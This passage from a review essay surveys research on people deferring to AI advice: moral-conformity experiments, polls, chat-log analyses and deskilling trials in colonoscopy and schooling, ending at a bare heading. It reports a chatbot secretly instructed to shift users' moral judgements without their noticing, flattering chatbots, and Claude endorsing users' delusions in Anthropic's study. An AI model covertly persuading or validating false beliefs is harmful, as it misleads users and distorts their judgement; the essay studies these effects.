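In the experiment, people who had found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse it on both dilemmas, while trust in AI didn't predict reversals on either. On the switch dilemma, 39% of people aged 65 or over reversed their judgement, compared with 23% of those under 30, although the older group had been more confident at the start. Age may not be the cause, because only 12% of the older participants had ever used a chatbot, compared with 84% of the younger ones. Some of the older participants may have been seeing fluent text from a machine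 for the first time.

Researchers can also measure deference without an answer key by giving people advice that nearly everyone would reject. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people sometimes misjudge the length of a line because everyone else in the room does. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), researchers at a laboratory of Sberbank, a Russian bank, adapted his experiment to moral dilemmas with 165 people. The answers that participants saw always contradicted generally accepted moral norms, and came from a majority of other people, an AI that answered briefly, or an AI that also explained its answers. The AI that gave explanations swayed people about as much as the human majority did.

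This result is more worrying than those of the laptop studies, because most people would call these changes mistakes. It also suggests that reasons do matter when the advice is hard to accept. People don't need reasons to accept advice to take the better price, but they probably do need them to accept advice to do something most people find wrong.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested hidden persuasion on 53 people. They rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to make their judgements stricter or more lenient, and four with a neutral one. The neutral chatbot didn't change their judgements. The persuasive chatbot produced large shifts in both directions, of 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations immediately and 1.0 to 2.1 two weeks later. Participants didn't notice the persuasion and found both chatbots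 equally convincing.

The effect grew over two weeks, whereas persuasion usually fades, so the study needs repeating with more than 53 people before anyone relies on the result. Participants' views on how severely to punish the acts didn't change, so their values may have shifted less than the title suggests. The effect also wasn't deference in the ordinary sense, because nobody had asked the chatbot for a verdict.

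These experiments all measured what people said was right, whereas *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) measured how much people lied when they could earn more by lying. Advice encouraging dishonesty made people lie more, whether an AI or a person wrote it, but advice encouraging honesty didn't make them more honest. Landes and colleagues likewise found that selfish advice influenced people more than generous advice. Both results may partly reflect where people started. Someone who already leans towards generosity has more room to become selfish, and someone who wants the money may welcome an excuse.

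### Saying no to AI and listening anyway

When asked in general terms, most people don't want moral advice from a machine. In four studies with 2,604 people, Myers and Everett found that participants trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. They were particularly wary of utilitarian advice, which judges an act by its total consequences and may recommend sacrificing one person to save several. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human.

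People may be influenced by an adviser they distrust. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covered 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants trusted human advisers more than AI ones, but still tended to adjust their moral judgements towards the AI's advice. A survey that measures only trust would therefore underestimate how much the advice affects people who read it.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared people's preferences with and without the advice in front of them. They took 20 dilemmas from Kwame Anthony Appiah's column, The Ethicist, and had GPT-4 answer them in his style. The 642 participants fell into three groups:

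| What participants saw | What they had to choose | Share of choices for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Whose advice they would prefer | 72.6% |
| Both answers, with their sources | Which answer was more useful | 53.2% |
| Both answers, without their sources | Which answer was more useful | 46.3% |

The first two rows come from separate groups who answered different questions, so the difference between them doesn't show that anyone warmed to AI after seeing what it could do. Someone may find a chatbot's answer more useful to read and still want to take the problem to a person. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the change of question may explain part of the drop. The 53.2% figure is also close to the even split we would expect if people couldn't tell which answer was better.

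The last two rows make a fair comparison because both groups answered the same question about the same texts. Naming the sources lowered the AI's score by about seven percentage points. That is a real bias against the AI, but a much smaller one than the first row suggests.

On four of the 20 dilemmas, people chose the AI less often after seeing its advice. These tended to be less emotional problems, such as whether it is okay to move other people's unattended things on a beach. Appiah had said plainly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract. Some people seem to want a verdict, and an assistant that leaves every decision to the user wouldn't give them one.

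### Choosing whom to ask

Participants in experiments usually receive advice without asking for it, whereas people outside the laboratory decide whether to ask an AI and then which answers to take seriously.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied that choice with 121 people in the US and the UK. Participants completed a questionnaire about their values, then read eight dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. Suppose Priya cares more about her friends than about success, and must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation. One adviser tells her to go because attending shows she cares. Another tells her to go because it will help her reputation. The third tells her to stay at home because caring for a friend also means not wearing herself out.

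In 40% of cases, participants said they would ask the adviser that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. They chose the adviser that matched both their values and the expected decision in 31% of cases, and the one that matched only the decision in 29%.

Park and colleagues inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire and didn't ask people what they would do. Priya may care about friendship more than success and still want to stay at home that night, in which case the adviser who was supposed to challenge her was agreeing with her. The result may therefore not show that people want to hear an argument against their own view. If it does, it is good news, because those people aren't asking for flattery. It would also seem to conflict with the experiments in which people preferred a chatbot that took their side in a quarrel, though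 it is easier to welcome disagreement about someone else's party than about one's own behaviour.

The same people were more cautious about handing over a task. They refused all three advisers in 12% of cases when the question was whom to consult, in 27% when an adviser would draft a message for them to review, and in 38% when it would act for them. Someone may accept an AI's advice on how to answer an apology without letting it send the reply. People whose values pointed strongly one way were more likely to refuse advice and drafts. These were hypothetical choices, made without seeing how the advisers would handle the new tasks, so people might refuse less often when they are busy and the draft looks fine.

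In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 Americans and found that the more often people prayed and attended services, the more often they said they sought moral advice from a chatbot. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33 in two separate samples, so religious practice accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how often people reported seeking this advice.

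Most of the link between religious practice and asking chatbots for moral advice came from a general habit of seeking such advice. Religious participants also consulted other people and non-religious sources more often. A smaller and less certain part came from a tendency to agree that chatbots are trusted authorities on morals. In the first sample, religious practice still predicted this belief after the researchers allowed for age, education, income, social status and politics, but in the second the relationship was no longer statistically significant. The evidence therefore does not establish that religious people grant AI moral authority, though they do seem to ask it for moral advice more often.

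People who ask a chatbot for advice don't necessarily follow it, and Zheng and colleagues don't claim that they do. Someone who also asks a priest, a sister and a friend is better placed to notice when the chatbot's answer is odd.

### Ratings and taste

Suppose an assistant gives every painting a score out of five, and Omar sees the score before he sees the painting. If he prefers the paintings with high scores, the scores may have influenced him, or they may accurately reflect which paintings are good. Researchers can separate these explanations by making up the scores at random. Those scores carry no information about the paintings, so if Omar still prefers the ones with high scores, the scores must have influenced him.

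The best-known experiments of this kind are older than today's chatbots and tested recommendation systems, which predict what a customer will like. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2003), Dan Cosley and colleagues asked users of a film website to re-rate some films. When the site displayed a false prediction above or below a user's earlier rating, the new rating tended to shift towards the prediction.

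That might only show that people are unsure how many stars to give a film they half remember. But in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues found that people who had just watched a television programme also moved their ratings towards a prediction, which the researchers had made up. The effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was, which makes it better evidence of deference than the laptop studies, where the adviser's record made no clear difference. The same group later found that people would pay roughly 12% to 17% more for a song for each extra star in its predicted rating, so the effect isn't limited to how people use a rating scale.

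Rankings can affect taste too. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) let 14,341 people listen to and download songs by unknown bands. Some participants could see how often earlier members of their group had downloaded each song. One song that ranked near the middle among people who saw no counts came first out of 48 in one of these groups and 40th in another. The counts came from other listeners, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would give a machine's ranking the same weight.

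People might defer less to AI on questions of morality and taste. They tend to think AI gives better recommendations than humans for products meant for practical use but worse ones for products meant for pleasure, according to research summarised in *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*. But although people also say they don't want moral advice from AI, it sways them when they read it.

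All this is thin evidence about chatbots. A predicted rating is only a number, but a chatbot can tell Omar to notice how the light falls on a woman's hands. If he then sees it for himself, he has learned something about the painting and isn't deferring. An experiment could separate learning from deference by having an assistant praise randomly chosen paintings, sometimes with only a verdict and sometimes by pointing out a feature that is really there. If the verdict alone raised people's opinion of a painting as much as pointing out a feature did, they would be taking the assistant's word for its beauty. Testing them again a month later, without the assistant, would show whether they still liked the painting.

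## Finding deference in everyday use

Researchers who study deference outside the laboratory use chat logs, histories that volunteers donate, and surveys, because in ordinary life nobody gives people randomly chosen advice and measures how much their opinions change.

A log of Ruth's chat about whether she may cut down the beech contains her question and the answer. It doesn't include her call to the tree surgeon or show whether she had already made up her mind and only wanted support. If she donates her whole chat history, researchers can also see whether she asks such questions more often than she did two years ago, and they can ask her about it. But few people will share their chats, and those who do may be unusual. A pollster can reach a representative sample but has to rely on what people remember. Ruth might also tell a pollster that she doesn't use AI for personal advice, because she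 thinks of her question as one about a tree.

The number of questions people ask AI can be a misleading measure of deference. Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026), an essay by an anthropologist and an AI researcher, reports that Ask Delphi, a website that gave moral verdicts, received 3 million queries within weeks in 2021. One of the essay's examples of what people ask AI is about exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child. Whoever asked that was presumably testing the machine rather than facing that choice. The essay also cites a study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 49% of messages sought information or advice, a category broad enough to include both requests for recipes and questions about divorce.

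### Requests for a verdict

A narrower measure comes from Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*. Cheng also led the experiments on flattering advice, but this study looks at how people word their personal questions. Oracle use means asking an AI to supply the judgement or decision itself, not material for making it. The typology covers four tasks and gives each an oracle role and a non-oracle counterpart. Here it is applied to Ruth's beech:

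| Task | Oracle role | Example | Non-oracle role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter | "Is my neighbour angry with me?" | Contextualizer | "What might her silence mean?" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator | "Am I being selfish?" | Deliberator | "How might each of us see this?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker | "Should I fell it?" | Strategist | "What are my options for getting more light?" |
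| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer | "Write her a note saying the tree is coming down." | Editor | "Here is my note. Make it warmer." |

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave each message one of these eight labels or none. In a check on 219 messages, it agreed with each of two human annotators nearly three quarters of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other about as often. That is good enough for comparing large groups of messages, though many individual labels are debatable.

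The larger difficulty is that a question's wording is only a loose guide to how far the person will defer to the answer. People ask a friend "Am I being selfish?" even when they fully intend to argue, and they rarely ask a friend to list perspectives. Cheng and colleagues say that they measure how people ask, not what they do with the answers, and they don't judge which questions are reasonable to leave to an AI.

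### How often people ask this way

The study uses two public collections. WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024, and a first filter for personal content left 60,376 prompts. ThoughtTrace adds 8,526 prompts that 1,058 people wrote in 2026. Only 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts fit any of the eight roles.

Within those, the share of requests that took the oracle form varied greatly by task. It was over 90% when people wanted to understand somebody or judge right and wrong, slightly more than half when they wanted help expressing themselves, and about 45% when they were choosing what to do.

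The overall share of oracle requests in WildChat didn't change significantly over its 14 months. Among personal questions, the shares of interpreter and evaluator requests grew, while the share of strategist requests shrank. The study tested eight roles, and both increases only just reached statistical significance. The evaluator increase was no longer significant when the researchers gave every user equal weight. WildChat ends in May 2024, before any of today's models existed.

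The donated histories cover a much later period, from December 2022 to August 2026. Fifty-two Americans put 140,834 of their messages to ChatGPT or Claude through a tool that labelled them and sent the researchers only the labels. The odds that a given person's personal question took an oracle form rose by 40% a year. At that rate, someone who asked half of their personal questions that way would ask 58% that way a year later and 66% after two years.

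However, oracle requests stayed flat as a share of everything these people typed, partly because they asked for ghost-writing less often. The share rose when the two writing roles were excluded. These people also sent roughly twice as many messages each year as the year before, so the number of oracle requests per person more than doubled annually.

The number of requests for a verdict may have grown only because people now use chatbots for more things. The growing share of these requests among the same person's questions is better evidence of a change in habit. It still isn't evidence of overreliance, because the models improved greatly over those years, and it can be sensible to ask a better model for its verdict more often.

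In ThoughtTrace, people aged 34 and under made oracle requests, which ask for a verdict, more often than older people. Men made them more often than women, and weekly users more often than occasional ones. Younger donors also tended to make more of these requests, but the relationship fell just short of significance, as one might expect with 52 people. The donors were also far from typical. Of 932 people who started the survey, 139 used a chatbot regularly for personal matters and had enough past conversations to qualify, and just over a third of those finished.

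### What people think they ask

Before seeing any analysis, the donors ranked how often they used AI in each role. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role, though that is nearly twice as many as would be expected from guessing among the eight roles.

People tended to underestimate how much they used AI in oracle roles. When an oracle role was among someone's actual top three, they ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for non-oracle roles. As a group, they ranked decision-maker third, though it came first in their messages, and deliberator second, though it came second to last.

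Cheng and colleagues read this as people failing to notice how much they hand over, but caution that donors may have understood the roles differently from the program that labelled them. That caution deserves more weight than they give it. Suppose Helen, the head teacher, asks "Was I unfair to him?", reads the answer, disagrees with half of it and thinks for an hour. She would honestly report that AI helps her deliberate, because that is how she used the answer. The program would label her question as a request for a verdict, because the label describes only how she asked.

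The donors' reactions partly count against this explanation. After seeing the results alongside examples from their own chats, 92% agreed that the report reflected their use, and 35 of the 52 expressed surprise. One had no idea that they were asking what to think or do in 66% of their requests. Accepting a language model's account of one's own habits is a small act of deference, but these people could check the account against their own messages.

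Twenty-five donors thought they used AI about the right amount, 23 thought they used it more than they would like, and 4 thought they used it less. When the researchers asked how an AI should answer personal questions, only 6 leaned towards being told what to do, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and 24 wanted an equal mix. One donor wrote that they ask AI to decide when they are under stress or facing something big, and go back to working things out for themselves when life calms down. In a log, that would appear as a burst of oracle use followed by a decline. It is hard to say whether this is a lapse or a sensible use of help, since the biggest decisions are the ones people most need to make their own.

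### What draws out the question

To test whether people word things differently for a machine, Cheng and colleagues had 520 people talk with a partner, labelled either as an AI or as another participant, about a decision they were facing. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to partners labelled as an AI and 11.1% of messages to those labelled as another participant.

The "human" was a language model playing the part, and differences in its replies may explain some of the gap. The gap appeared by people's second message, after a single reply (16.9% against 7.9%). But the comparison was with an anonymous stranger, who has no particular reason to know whether someone should change jobs. Fewer people would hold back from asking a sister or a careers adviser for a verdict. Among people talking to the labelled AI, those who had described AI more warmly beforehand were also more likely to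 ask it for a verdict.

The assistant's manner also has an effect. In a three-week trial, 1,015 people were randomly assigned a chatbot that flattered them, challenged them, or did neither, and they sent 95,405 messages in total. Because the assignment was random, the differences between groups can be attributed to the chatbots' behaviour.

| Chatbot | Share of messages that were oracle requests |
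|---|---|
| Flattering | 5.4% |
| Challenging | 5.5% |
| Balanced | 4.4% |

A chatbot that contradicted people received just as many requests for verdicts as one that flattered them, so the effect isn't specific to flattery. Perhaps people are more likely to ask which side an assistant is on when it takes sides. The effect is about one extra request per hundred messages. If each verdict had made people want the next one more, the differences between the groups should have widened over the three weeks, but they did not.

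### Conversations that could lead people astray

Anthropic has access to far more conversations than any volunteer study. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values. They measured potential rather than actual disempowerment because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or did next.

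| Category | What could go wrong | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user ends up believing something false | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands over moral judgement | The user says they trust only Claude's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user hands over personal decisions | The user leaves many decisions to Claude in several parts of life |

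They also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, depending on it, and being in a vulnerable state. The more severe these conditions were, the more often conversations showed disempowerment potential.

Severe cases were rare. The most common of the three kinds, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still produce about 76,000 such cases daily.

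The average also hides large differences between subjects. Including moderate cases, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had disempowerment potential, as did about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The figure was below 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations and so pulled the average well below the rate for subjects such as relationships.

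In much of the reality distortion, Claude deferred to the user. Typically the user arrived already suspecting that they were being followed, or believing that they had a divine mission, and Claude endorsed the belief. The other two categories come closer to people deferring to Claude. Some people repeatedly asked whether they were wrong and whether a partner was manipulative, accepted labels such as "toxic" or "narcissistic", and ended relationships because of them. Others asked what to say to a romantic interest and seem to have repeatedly sent Claude's wording unchanged.

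The researchers also found signs that harm had followed from false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and from actions in 0.018%, including people who sent a message Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". The researchers found no signs of harm from value judgements, but one would expect that even if such harm were common. Someone who has absorbed Claude's view of their brother thinks that this is simply what their brother is like, so they have no reason to report that something went wrong. Sharma and colleagues think all these figures are probably underestimates.

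In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average in all three categories. Ratings were also above average where the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, but below average where there were signs of harm to the user's actions or value judgements. Those signs often included regret. The high ratings fit the experiments in which people preferred a chatbot that took their side in a quarrel. But a thumbs-up covers the whole conversation, so some users may just have been grateful for a well-written letter, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker reply.

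The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, though the rise was gradual. The rise may also reflect a change in who leaves ratings. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people may leave ratings to complain about broken code, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated.

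Anthropic was studying its own product, and two of the four researchers worked there. Claude models screened and rated the conversations. On test cases, 95% of the ratings came within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a conversation that a person rated mild could be rated moderate and still count as agreement. Outsiders can't inspect the conversations, and the company would benefit from a low number. But it published a finding that reflects badly on the industry's habit of training models on users' approval, and it released its instructions so that others can run the same analysis on rival assistants.

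The two studies' rates can't be compared directly, and neither is a rate of overreliance. Cheng and colleagues count every request for a verdict, while Sharma and colleagues rate someone who occasionally asks what Claude thinks is right as only a mild case.

### What people tell pollsters

Surveys show how widely people seek advice from AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter did so daily. Pew reports figures for particular uses in *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* and breaks them down by age in *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

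| Uses a chatbot for | All adults | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% | 54% | 20% |
| Medical advice | 20% | 27% | 11% |
| News | 13% | 15% | 8% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Companionship | 4% | 7% | 1% |

Pew's list has no entry for moral or political advice. The closest entries are emotional support and news, but neither fits well. Someone who asks an assistant whether to forgive a brother might tick emotional support or nothing at all.

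In June, Pew asked 3,488 adults about health in more detail. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. The difference from the 20% found four months earlier doesn't mean use jumped, because a list of eight reasons brings to mind uses, such as looking up a lab result, that a single question about "medical advice" doesn't. A quarter of adults used chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. This last group is the most interesting for deference because they were making a decision, but the survey doesn't show how many saw a doctor, or chose not to, because of the chatbot's answer.

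Among the health users, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% unhelpful. Those ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because people judged a model's answers badly when researchers had a key to check them against.

In Britain, a poll of 2,000 adults for the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, found that 21% of adults, and 42% of Generation Z, use AI for personal guidance. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports that 54% of these users said it was more helpful than family and friends, and another 30% said it was equally helpful. People who found AI unhelpful have presumably stopped asking it for guidance, which would raise these figures. Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice* had earlier found that 18% had asked AI about personal problems. The two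 polls used different pollsters and questions, so the three-point gap is not evidence of a trend.

More people seem to trust AI on health than use it for that. Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* reports that 67% of respondents trusted language models on health. Americans are more pessimistic about AI in general. In Pew's February survey, 40% expected it to harm society over the next 20 years, and adults under 30, who use chatbots for advice the most, were more pessimistic than older adults. A person can fear AI's effect on jobs and still believe what a chatbot tells them about a rash, so a general question about attitudes to AI is a poor way to find out who defers to it.

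According to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), the price-comparison service Uswitch found that 18% of UK adults, and 40% of Generation Z, had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without a second opinion. These figures measure reliance rather than deference, and the report doesn't explain how Uswitch chose or questioned its sample. Uswitch also has a reason to recommend second opinions, because it sells comparisons.

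Surveys and logs can give very different figures even when both are accurate. Suppose 100 people each send 100 messages a month, and 20 of them send five messages about personal problems. A pollster would report that 20% of users seek personal advice, while an analyst with the logs would report that 1% of messages do. Surveys are better for learning how many people a problem could affect, and logs are better for learning what share of a chatbot's use it involves. Surveys are probably also more reliable about what people asked about than about how they asked. Most people remember whether they asked about their health, but the donors' rankings suggest that far fewer could say whether they had asked for options or for a decision.

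A better survey question would copy the laboratory design. It would ask people to recall the last time a chatbot advised them on something that mattered, and to say what they had been inclined to do beforehand, what the chatbot recommended, and what they did. Their memories of their original inclination would be unreliable, because people easily persuade themselves that they had always meant to do what they did. Researchers could use donated chat histories to confirm what the chatbot recommended, and sometimes the original inclination too, if the person had told the chatbot about it.

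## Checking for lasting dependence in people and societies

Someone who asks an assistant for more verdicts every year may still judge well without it. To find out whether people have come to depend on the assistant, researchers have to take it away from them and compare their judgment with that of people who never had it.

Suppose Daniel's birdwatching club runs such an experiment. Half the members, chosen by lot, use the assistant for a season, while the other half identify birds on their own. Everyone takes three tests of similar difficulty without the assistant, the last of them three months after the first group stops using it.

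| Birds identified correctly without help | Before | Mid-season | Three months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 70% | 62% | 69% |
| Non-users | 70% | 71% | 72% |

In mid-season the users are down eight points and the non-users are up one, so the assistant seems to have lowered the users' scores by nine points. Three months after they stop using it, the loss is only three points. Most of the drop came from lack of practice, or from expecting help, and it wore off. A researcher who tested people only while they were using the assistant would have reported three times the lasting loss.

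The users' scores also need to be compared with the non-users'. The users lost one point while the non-users gained two, so looking only at the users would understate the effect by two points. If the last test had included more young birds, which are hard to identify, everyone's score might have fallen, and only the comparison with non-users would show that the assistant hadn't caused the drop.

How hard people try while they have the assistant is even weaker evidence of lasting dependence, since someone who lets a calculator do a sum may still be able to do it as well as ever without one. Single-session experiments are also limited because they don't measure whether an effect lasts. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people did worse alone and gave up sooner after about ten minutes of AI help, but an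 effect that appears so quickly may also fade quickly.

### Doctors on the days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before with 648 from the three months after, all done without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The 19 doctors had 28 years' experience on average, so they had already learned to find adenomas without AI.

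A drop of six points is unlikely to be chance alone. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no record of how long the doctors looked, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks could matter a good deal.

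Lost skill also doesn't easily explain why the same doctors, with the software on, found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found with no help a few months earlier. That difference could be chance, but software of this kind usually raises detection. A change in the patients or the pace of work would explain both figures. The result also can't show whether any loss of skill would last, because the doctors were still using the software on other days and nobody withdrew it and tested them again.

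A longer study by Okumura and colleagues points the other way. It followed 53 endoscopists in Japan through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving at unaided work, and the others showed no significant change. Three years of ordinary practice may account for some of the improvement. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study reassuring but notes that it covered a single centre and that the research team included developers of the software. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cites another trial that found neither a gain nor a loss.

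*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. They may be right, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill in only one study, the Polish one.

Some skills also stop being worth keeping. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says they don't need to know. The comparison works less well for spotting adenomas, because doctors also have to check the software, and a doctor who has stopped looking won't see the adenomas it misses.

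### Students who never learn the skill

A student can become dependent on an assistant by never learning a skill, rather than by losing one. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Over four sessions, the pupils practised maths in three groups. One group used a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, another used a version that had teachers' hints and was instructed not to give away the answer, and the third had only their books and notes. Everyone then took an exam without help.

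The ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by 48%, and the version with hints raised them by 127%. Compared with pupils who had used neither, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower in the exam, and those who had used the version with hints scored about the same. The exam came straight after the practice, so the trial shows that some pupils learned less that day, but not that they became worse learners. The chatbot was also wrong on about half the practice problems. A current model would get nearly all of them right, which might make its explanations more useful but also make pupils more tempted to copy its answers.

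*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, October 2026) reported a larger and apparently more worrying trial at the University of Maryland. The researchers randomly chose which of 30 instructors would offer students a tutor built on GPT-4o that drew on the course materials. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Across all the courses, the drop was 0.29 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Students with access also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments.

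But Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the tutor, and about 40% of those opened it only once. If the whole drop in grades had fallen on those students, each would have lost about two and a half standard deviations, enough to move an average student into the bottom 1%. Differences between instructors seem a likelier cause. There were so few instructors that one group may by chance have had more instructors who marked strictly or ran quizzes on the course website. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the university is still holding back a wider release. That is reasonable, but the trial provides little evidence about dependence, because it measured grades in courses where the tutor was still available.

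Several trials have found learning gains. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half the classrooms, chosen at random, used Gemini in half their maths lessons for eight weeks. They set the goals, had pupils use Gemini in pairs and then led a class discussion. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile, and pupils who were already strong gained most. Google has an interest in the result, though an outside organisation wrote and ran the tests. The other classes kept their usual lessons, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from Gemini rather than from tablets, pair work or a well-planned discussion.

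*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) is better evidence about unaided ability because it relies mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. Students whose instructors had designed AI tools for the course gained about 0.32 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.59. A trial of AI tutoring for British school science, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), found a similar gain, but 31% of the pupils missed the final test, more of them from the group without the tutor.

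Few researchers have retested students later. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) did so with maths exercises in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*. Students did best on the delayed test when the AI was part of a routine that required them to master each step before moving on, but even those gains were only marginally significant.

Differences in what students ask for may explain much of the disagreement between these trials. In Sierra Leone, pupils mainly wanted a direct answer in 5% of conversations, and Gemini gave a solution in about 2% of its messages. At Maryland, 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 11% were for practice or help preparing for a test. A student using a chatbot alone the night before a deadline is more like the Maryland students, and has no teacher there to start a discussion.

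### A brain recording and its critics

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) is one of the best-known studies of dependence and one of the smallest. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people to write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, while scalp sensors recorded their brain activity. Activity in different parts of the brain was least connected in the ChatGPT group, and most of that group couldn't accurately quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. The researchers suggested that users build up a "cognitive debt".

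The recordings from the first three sessions were made during use, so they show only that people did less of the work when ChatGPT did more of it. The fourth session came closer to a test of lasting effects. Eighteen people came back and swapped conditions, so nine who had always used ChatGPT now wrote without it. Their brain activity was less connected than that of people who had been writing unaided from the start, but those people had three sessions of practice that the nine lacked, which could explain the difference.

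In a published comment, Milan Stankovic and colleagues also criticise the study's sample size, analysis of the recordings and inconsistent reporting of results. Less connected brain activity isn't necessarily a sign of worse thinking either, since practised people often need less effort for the same task. Not remembering one's own essay is a clearer sign that something was missing, and a teacher could check for it without sensors.

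### Moral judgement and taste

Nobody seems to have tested whether asking an assistant about right and wrong for months leaves people less able to judge alone. The closest evidence is the experiment in which a chatbot secretly argued with 53 people, whose moral judgements were still shifted two weeks later. This shows that persuasion can last, but it doesn't show dependence, because someone who has changed their mind about one case may still be just as good at thinking about the next.

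The test is harder to run without an answer key, but still possible. Suppose half of 200 head teachers, chosen at random, use an assistant for discipline cases for a year, and the rest don't. All of them write decisions on invented cases without help before the year starts and again some months after it ends. Graders who don't know which heads used the assistant record whether each decision considers the child who was hit, the pupil's life at home and what a fair punishment would be. The researchers also repeat Helen's check of changing an irrelevant detail. If the users got worse on these measures compared with the other heads, that would support Hills's worry about moral understanding. Howell's worry concerns feelings as well as reasons, so he would also want to know how the heads treated the pupils.

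On taste, there is some evidence about what people choose but almost none about how they judge. Ashton Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that Spotify users listened to a narrower range of music when they relied on its recommendations. Users whose listening became more varied over time did so mainly by moving away from the recommendations. People with narrow tastes may find recommendations more useful in the first place, so the study doesn't show that the recommendations narrowed anyone's taste. It also doesn't show whether listeners who turned the recommendations off would have trouble telling a good song from a dull one.

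### A thousand and one people and one adviser

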